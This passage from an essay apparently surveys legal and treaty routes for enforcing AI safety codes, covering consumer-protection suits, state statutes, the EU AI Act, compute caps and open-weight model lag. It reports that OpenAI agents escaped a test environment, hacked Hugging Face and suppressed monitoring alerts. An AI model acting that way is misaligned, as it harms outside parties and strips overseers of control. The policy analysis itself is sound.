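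The FTC built much of American privacy enforcement by holding companies to their own privacy policies. For a first offence, the agency usually obtains an order governing the company's conduct, and large fines usually follow only if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A first-time offender therefore faces a smaller threat than the $5 billion figure suggests.

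The FTC was already investigating AI companies when Trump left it off his list of enforcers. The day after the Accord's signing, an official confirmed that the agency was investigating companies including Anthropic and OpenAI over possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the FTC sent both firms civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* lists safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies among the subjects. The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's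 *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found a violation.

The states have their own consumer protection laws and have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said they would not hold their breath for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) also interprets the suits as a sign of impatience with Washington. The eight states allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe while its design put children and vulnerable users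 at risk. Most of the claims concern what the chatbot tells its users, although Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states also cite cybersecurity incidents.

California's suit, which Bonta filed on 16 November, concerns promises closer to those in safety codes. It stems from the July attack in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were getting out, while it assured the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also calls the testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants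 a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

If California wins, developers will have good reason to take their safety statements seriously, but also to make fewer of them, since a firm can avoid most deception claims by promising little. Vague promises are nearly as safe, because a court would struggle to find a falsehood in wording as loose as the Accord's. An announcement that a firm has hired an external auditor, by contrast, is either true or false, so the December 2026 deadlines may matter more in court than the Accord itself.

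### Statutes that enforce a firm's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, these large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must cover the firm's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models that the firm uses only internally. Sixteen firms made similar commitments in Seoul, but SB 53 makes them a legal duty, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

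The firm still decides what the framework says, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that promises to halt work on any model that could help make a biological weapon takes on much more legal risk than one that promises to consider appropriate safeguards. A statute that enforces whatever firms write may therefore push them towards promising less, unless someone sets a minimum.

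Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and on an older law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither that report nor coverage by CBS News and the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53, though the Hugging Face attack might have seemed an obvious first case for that law. The remedies may help explain this. OpenAI could easily absorb a million-dollar penalty, but a court order could force it to change how it tests models.

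New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue. It creates an office called DIGIT within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Large developers must register with DIGIT and regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, quarterly under current guidance, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and some incidents within 24, while California allows 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Letitia James,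 announced an enforcement unit in November.

New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that firms submit. SB 53 does not provide for an outside opinion on the quality of a framework. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits from 2028. This would legally require large developers to have an external auditor, which is the Accord's third layer.

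### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union passed its AI Act first and then commissioned a code to go with it. The Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they meet those duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for those that could cause large-scale harm. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

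A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the Act as one that does. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the Act still applies to it. Signing mainly gives a company a clearer idea of what the regulator will accept. This arrangement deals with non-signatories better than any purely voluntary code can, at least for firms that want European customers.

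Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It normally starts by requesting information, and a misleading answer can also lead to a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission sent its first requests in late August. One set covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

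The summer's AI agent escapes then became the main test. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information, and it had fined nobody.

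Lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research before release and the models were still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model gets out and affects the European market. Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the escapes showed a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts reject both arguments, the Act will have a large gap, since a model can evidently do damage before it goes on sale.

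### Contracts, insurance and negligence

A government can also give a code legal force by requiring the firms that sell it AI systems to follow the code. In the United States, a contractor that falsely certifies its compliance may then owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, which also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. The Justice Department has applied this law to cybersecurity promises. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle such a case. An AI developer that misled a federal customer about its safety framework could face a similar case, but a firm can avoid this liability by not selling to the government.

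Insurers could charge more to a developer that has no external auditor, or refuse to pay a claim if the developer lied about having one. This should work for medium-sized firms, but the richest developers can do without insurance, and no insurer would willingly cover the worst disasters that safety frameworks describe.

Negligence depends on whether someone who caused harm took reasonable care, and an industry code is evidence, but not proof, of what reasonable firms do. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their cargo. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By the same logic, an AI developer could comply fully with a weak code and still be found negligent.

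But the injured person has to show that carelessness caused actual harm, so negligence law does little about a skipped safety test that led to none. The suits so far mostly concern harm to users. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* mentions seven suits from early November 2025 that accuse OpenAI of negligence and other wrongs over ChatGPT's responses to people in crisis.

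| Route | Who can enforce it | Against whom | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons treaties, through national law | National prosecutors | Anyone under the state's jurisdiction | Prosecutions of individuals over weapons |
| Deception and consumer law | FTC and state attorneys general | Firms that deal with the public | FTC inquiry; suits by ten states against OpenAI |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | No reported case |
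| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | State authorities | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Requests for information; no fines |
| Procurement | Public buyers, prosecutors, whistleblowers | Suppliers | Settlements over cybersecurity promises |
| Insurance | Insurers | Policyholders | No prominent case over an AI code |
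| Negligence | People who suffered harm | Whoever caused it | Private suits against OpenAI |

Officials have so far used consumer law most, and it doesn't depend on any AI code. That partly supports the view that law is what binds firms. It also suggests that the newer statutes haven't yet been shown to work.

### What a fine does to the incentive

The compliance inequality shows how much a fine might achieve. In the earlier example, the chance of detection was 0.3, L was $300 million and F was $500 million. The expected cost of a breach was therefore $240 million, too little to deter a firm that could gain $400 million.

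Now suppose the firm has a turnover of $20,000 million and faces the European maximum fine of 3%. Treating euros and dollars as equal, the fine adds 600 to L. The expected cost becomes 0.3 × (900 + 500) = 420, so the firm would no longer profit from a breach worth 400.

But this assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine every time it discovers a breach. To deter this firm, the fine has to be at least 533 million, or 89% of the maximum. With only an even chance of the full fine after detection, the expected cost would be 0.3 × (300 + 300 + 500) = 330, and the firm would go ahead. Politics could make a full fine even less likely, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

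By this measure, American state penalties are negligible. A fine of $1 million raises the expected cost from $240 million to $240.3 million. Penalties that accumulate would raise it more. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A breach that lasted a year could add $365 million to L and bring the expected cost to about $350 million.

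State laws may have more effect on the chance of detection. If incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits raised that chance from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected cost with a $1 million fine would be 0.5 × (301 + 500) = 400.5. That is barely enough to deter the breach worth 400, but the fine is only one six-hundredth of the European one. So a legislature that can't agree on heavy fines could still do a good deal to deter breaches by making them harder to hide.

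Reporting duties help only with incidents the firm has noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about law is that it is slow. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until two years after the AI Act came into force. Existing law can partly make up for this delay. California sued OpenAI within four months of the company's first disclosure about Hugging Face, although the case could last for years. The European arrangement also helps, because experts can revise a code without amending the statute behind it.

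Enforcement could also make firms less candid, which may be a more serious problem. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that such reports can be used against the firm that wrote them. If the European fine adds 600 to L but firms become so secretive that the probability of detection falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the expected cost of a breach falls from 0.3 × 800 = 240 without the fine to 0.15 × 1,400 = 210 with it. The usual reply is that the law should make disclosure compulsory and punish concealment, as it does in California and New York. Whether this works depends on how often someone inside the firm is willing to speak up.

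Box-ticking is a danger because much of what these statutes require is paperwork. The National Law Review advises developers to begin preparing for the RAISE Act by writing a "coverage memorandum". Good records make it easier to catch a firm that ignores its own rules. Auditors can go further, and the House draft would give licensed auditors full access to a developer's records, staff and systems every six months. But an auditor who checks only whether a firm follows its framework will pass the firm even if the framework is poor.

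Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, would be harder to see. OpenAI's call for national rules may be sincere, but it may also reflect a preference for one lenient law over many strict ones. The worry that big firms will use regulation to burden small rivals seems weaker, because firms with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the heaviest duties in California and New York. Having several enforcers also helps, because a developer that won over one would still face the others, and the attorneys general who have sued OpenAI come from both parties.

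Firms might also leave a jurisdiction to avoid its laws. Moving is a difficult way to escape the RAISE Act, which covers models that a firm develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever its headquarters are. The AI Act likewise applies to models on the European market, including open-weight models with systemic risk. To avoid these laws, a firm would have to give up its customers there as well as move its offices. California has the most to lose from a departure. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, yet Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI. A developer with no customers or assets in a jurisdiction remains largely out of its reach.

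American state laws also face the threat of pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides them. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned of a disruptive "patchwork" of state rules. The different deadlines for reporting incidents are a fair example. A firm can usually satisfy every state by meeting the strictest deadline, but that lets the strictest state set policy for the whole country.

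Congress and the White House have tried several ways to pre-empt state AI laws. The Senate rejected a broad proposal 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws they considered onerous, but Broadband Breakfast reported six months later that the effort had stalled in the courts. The House draft of June 2026 would have barred states from regulating how firms build AI systems for three years, in exchange for the federal audits and daily fines. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models.

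For anyone who wants law behind the codes, it matters which state laws a federal statute overrides. A statute that overrides all of them leaves the country worse protected than before if it is weak, whereas one that overrides only weaker state laws sets a minimum that states can exceed. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to set such a minimum and to include audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte, her co-author on the bill, had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

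## The case for limits that can be counted and checked

Even in California and New York, where the law requires developers to follow safety frameworks, the developers write those frameworks themselves. Some people therefore want a numerical limit that leaves developers nothing to interpret. They usually propose capping the computation used to train a model and sending inspectors to check.

### Why a large reward defeats a norm

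*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) explains why norms among firms and researchers might not be enough. It argues that such norms work if people agree on the aim and nobody would gain much by breaking them. Its example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety measures for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) after a moratorium on the research. The biologists wanted to resume their work and cared what their colleagues thought of them.

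Colleagues' disapproval would matter much less to a firm expecting a fortune from being first, or to a government expecting a military advantage. AI researchers agreed on principles at their own Asilomar conference, but not on any concrete measures to contain risk. National law is stronger, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect it to struggle in an international race, because a country that restrains its own developers may fall behind one that doesn't.

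The compliance inequality, g ≤ p(L + F), shows how inspection could help. In the earlier example L + F was $800 million, so even a firm certain to be caught would break its promise for a gain of $1 billion. But an inspector who finds a forbidden training run halfway through can stop it, which reduces g because the firm never gets the model it hoped to profit from. F may also be a weak deterrent. Rivals normally keep agreements because each can retaliate later, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that a single breach might make the cheat too powerful for anyone to retaliate against.

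The paper finds a strong precedent for only one multilateral option, non-proliferation combined with norms of use, which it calls NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under NPT+, a few powers would keep the technology, agree on how to use it, stop it from spreading and offer everyone else a share of the benefits. Great powers like this option because it preserves their lead. It also needs less intrusive inspection, partly because the tenth country to get a weapon upsets the balance of power far less than the first.

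However, NPT+ would not limit what American or Chinese developers build, since they would already be inside the club. If the danger lies in development itself, verified limits would address more of it. But Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The leading powers already had nuclear weapons when they gave up biological ones. They did so without inspections, and the Soviet Union then cheated.

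New START is a weak counterexample because it capped weapons that the United States and Russia already had in abundance. Once a country can answer any attack with a devastating second strike, one more warhead adds little. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar plateau. If each more capable model keeps bringing a large advantage, the temptation to break a cap will persist. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation may have to be the foundation of any regime, but they do not choose between NPT+, verified limits and an international monopoly on the most advanced AI.

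### Which features make a weapon controllable

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts at arms control from the medieval crossbow to cluster munitions. It concludes that success depends on how desirable control is to states and how feasible it is. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to stability. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states have kept them because they are far more useful.

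The feasibility of a limit depends on whether states can draw a clear line, keep to it, check that others do, and win over everyone whose cooperation they need. A clear rule can still be hard to keep. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that submarines once had to surface and give warning before they sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but surfacing left its submarines vulnerable to even lightly armed ships. In 1940 Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities, but this restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake.

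Both works concern what states do with military AI, and neither proposes a cap on private developers. Such a cap fares better on the same features than AI as a whole does.

| Feature | AI as a whole | A cap on training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High in the eyes of many militaries, though largely unproven | Still high, because a cap gives up future models |
| Perceived horribleness | No single injury or event that people associate with AI | Depends on how many governments fear a catastrophe |
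| Clarity | Poor, since people disagree on what counts as AI | Good, since a training run is either above the number or below it |
| Ability to comply | Mixed, since many people can copy and alter software | Good, since a developer plans the size of a run in advance |
| Ability to verify | Poor, since software is invisible from outside | Fair for large runs, poor for small ones |
| Number of actors needed | Many | Few, as long as a run needs thousands of chips |

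A cap therefore makes control more feasible but does little to make it more desirable. A government that expects AI to decide future wars won't accept a limit just because it is easy to count. Scharre and Lamberth also found that an agreement's legal status had little to do with its success. States mostly showed restraint because they feared that rivals would respond in kind. On that reasoning, the United States would restrain its developers only while it could see China doing the same.

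Their history also gives reason for caution about numerical limits. They expect early rules on a new technology to work better if those rules address a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details. Before the First World War, states had banned gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by covering any laser weapon designed to blind, whatever its power. An amount of training computation is also a technical detail, and developers may reach the same capability another way.

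### Thresholds that trigger duties and caps that forbid

The laws now in force use numbers only to determine which developers have extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither law requires a developer to stop when it crosses the threshold. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

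A cap forbids the training itself. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, who work at MIRI, wrote a full draft treaty with these numbers:

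- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must first show its code and data to an international technical body. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must both approve the run.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that already exists is illegal above 10²³.

The cap is a hundredth of California's threshold. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5×10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they expect better methods to get more capability from each operation. As a precedent for limits below what countries already have, they cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required navies to scrap dozens of large warships.

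Like the weapons treaties, the draft would reach developers through their governments. MIRI describes penalties ranging from closer monitoring to sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow military strikes on a facility. Scher and colleagues concede that no political will exists for such an agreement and that it would mean giving up useful AI. That sacrifice makes sense if, as they believe, the alternative is a serious chance of human extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is much lower could accept the same method with a higher limit.

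### What inspectors could and could not check

Chips are the easiest to count because so few firms make them. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them on machines that only ASML can supply. An authority could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it to a data centre.

How easily it could then find a forbidden run depends on the run's size. The table below gives the number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, that would complete a run in 90 days at half their maximum speed, and the power that the chips alone would draw at 700 watts each.

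| Training run | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 26,000 | 18 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 2,600 | 1.8 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 260 | 180 kilowatts |
| 10²³ FLOP | About 26 | 18 kilowatts |

A site that draws 18 megawatts is hard to hide from the power company or from satellites that can detect its heat, but a few hundred chips could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Lower caps are therefore harder to verify, and a cap low enough to satisfy MIRI is much harder to police than one at California's level.

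Inspectors also can't tell from power use whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, since the same chips can do both. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access, and hope to replace some of it with tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips. Occasional visits would be much weaker. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could change its software after the inspectors left, and a 90-day training run could begin and end between two visits six months apart.

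To stop developers from training in secret, the draft treaty would allow more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half speed, they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chip limit does much to enforce the cap on training. But they could reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of existing models, in less than five months. The treaty would have to rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and the fear of punishment to detect or deter that kind of breach.

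A cheat might also link several small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, and it restricts research into training across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to track down the chips that firms have already bought, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the world total.

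Inspecting private developers may at least be easier than inspecting armies. Emery‑Xu and colleagues observe that firms are exposed to national and international law in a way that states are not, and that a government might welcome outside monitors to reassure its rivals about its firms. They doubt this opportunity will last, because governments will probably take more direct control as the technology becomes more powerful.

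### When the same capability needs less computation

The main objection to a fixed compute limit is that developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less compute. If a capability takes C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will take C ÷ rᵗ after t years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that r has historically been about 3. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1×10²⁵ after two years and 3.7×10²⁴ after three. If r were 6, it would take about 2.8×10²⁴ after two years.

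So if a capability takes just enough computation to meet California's threshold today, the computation it needs would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over two years at the threefold rate, and in about 15 months at the sixfold rate. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

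This matters more for a cap than for a threshold that triggers duties. A legislature that wants to regulate whoever is at the frontier can rely on a fixed threshold for years, provided that leading developers keep using more computation. A cap is meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a dangerous capability, so it fails once someone can get that capability from a run the cap permits.

The authority could lower the compute cap on a schedule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the authority would have to cut the draft's cap from 10²⁴ to 3.7×10²² FLOP within three years to hold capability constant. The draft allows for revisions, and the head of the technical body could make an urgent change immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block the cut each year.

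Another answer is to count chips, which are harder to hide than a calculation. But the permitted number of unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate. It would start at 16 H100s, already about what a well-funded university lab has, and drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and 0.6 after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so 0.6 of one equals roughly two to six PCs. Within a few years the authority would be monitoring small businesses and people who own several gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

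They would therefore slow the improvement itself by restricting research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance these methods, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Ordinary users would keep today's models and could get new ones for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but they would go without better general-purpose models, perhaps for decades. Researchers would lose the freedom to work on a large part of their field.

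The research ban is also vague, a problem that numerical limits were supposed to remove. In MIRI's account, it covers methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". That is not a countable limit, and a researcher could dispute what it covers as easily as a firm can dispute what qualifies as robust controls under the White House Accord.

A cap on training computation also doesn't limit the computation a model uses after training. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that their treaty would work less well the longer governments wait.

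### Whether numbers replace norms

Current law uses numbers only to determine which developers the norms apply to, and most of what the norms require is set out in a code or the developer's own framework. A cap would go further and replace one important norm, the Seoul promise not to develop a model that is too risky. Firms would no longer choose their own limits, and they could not reinterpret the cap when a competitor got ahead.

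Even with such limits, most provisions in codes of conduct would still concern how developers behave. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would still have to judge whether a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP was safe enough to continue. A cap on training compute would not have made OpenAI contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face, though a low enough cap would have prevented OpenAI from training the models behind them.

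MIRI's own route to a treaty starts with norms. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then give each other advance notice of major training runs, much as the Hague Code's subscribers do for missile launches. Only after that would they begin negotiating verifiable limits.

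## The case that capabilities spread too fast for any code

A treaty like MIRI's would take years to negotiate, and developers who trail the leaders now catch up in months. Some researchers conclude that any rule on the leading firms, whether a code, a law or a cap, can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. They want governments to use the delay to build defences and control how people use AI, so that society can cope once such capabilities are widely available.

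The argument is about diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. The diffusion lag is the time a capability takes to reach a given group of followers. For codes of conduct, the most important followers are people who download open-weight models, because they can do so without having signed anything.

### Preparing for the spread

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains the view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could soon make it much easier for terrorists to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, and that society isn't ready. But she doubts governments could keep such models from terrorists indefinitely, because of the same falling costs that undermine a fixed compute cap.

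Toner therefore thinks a policy's goal matters. A government that wants to track progress at the frontier can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters, but one that wants to stop novices from engineering smallpox has to restrict a fixed level of capability. A couple of years after the first model reaches that level, a model that matches it may run on a gaming chip in a laptop. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

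Toner calls the time between a capability's arrival at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can get ready. To prepare for cyber attacks, they could have the best models built into common defensive software and help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. For biological attacks, they could stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks and fund vaccines that work on many pathogens. They can also lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting a capability before it arrives.

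Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They proposed taking the level of diffusion as given and reducing the resulting harm.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from phishing, so they think an email filter is often a better place to stop the attack. They also worry that confining AI to a few firms would create single points of failure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which also ran on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, lists what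 nuclear non-proliferation has required, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. MIRI would reply that AI needs advanced chips, but a limit on chips has to tighten as training methods improve.

None of these writers was mainly concerned with codes of conduct. Toner was responding to a proposal for lasting government restrictions, and she welcomes the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. But her argument applies more strongly to codes than to those restrictions, because a code covers only the developers who sign it.

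### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used this score in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* to calculate how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

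This test is generous to open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. When they required it to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. Even six months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are.

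A general score is a poor measure of any particular danger. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

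AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even then, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used few networks and none had active defenders. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly. In most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

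Other estimates for cyber tasks are close to these. Lee and Barry (2026) found that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Lyptus Research estimated that open models lag by about 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in general capability on the day each model's weights came out. It was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. The lag then grows until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December. Epoch's average includes these waiting periods, which is one reason it can be longer than a release-day figure.

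| Measurement | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months on average, 6 by a stricter test |
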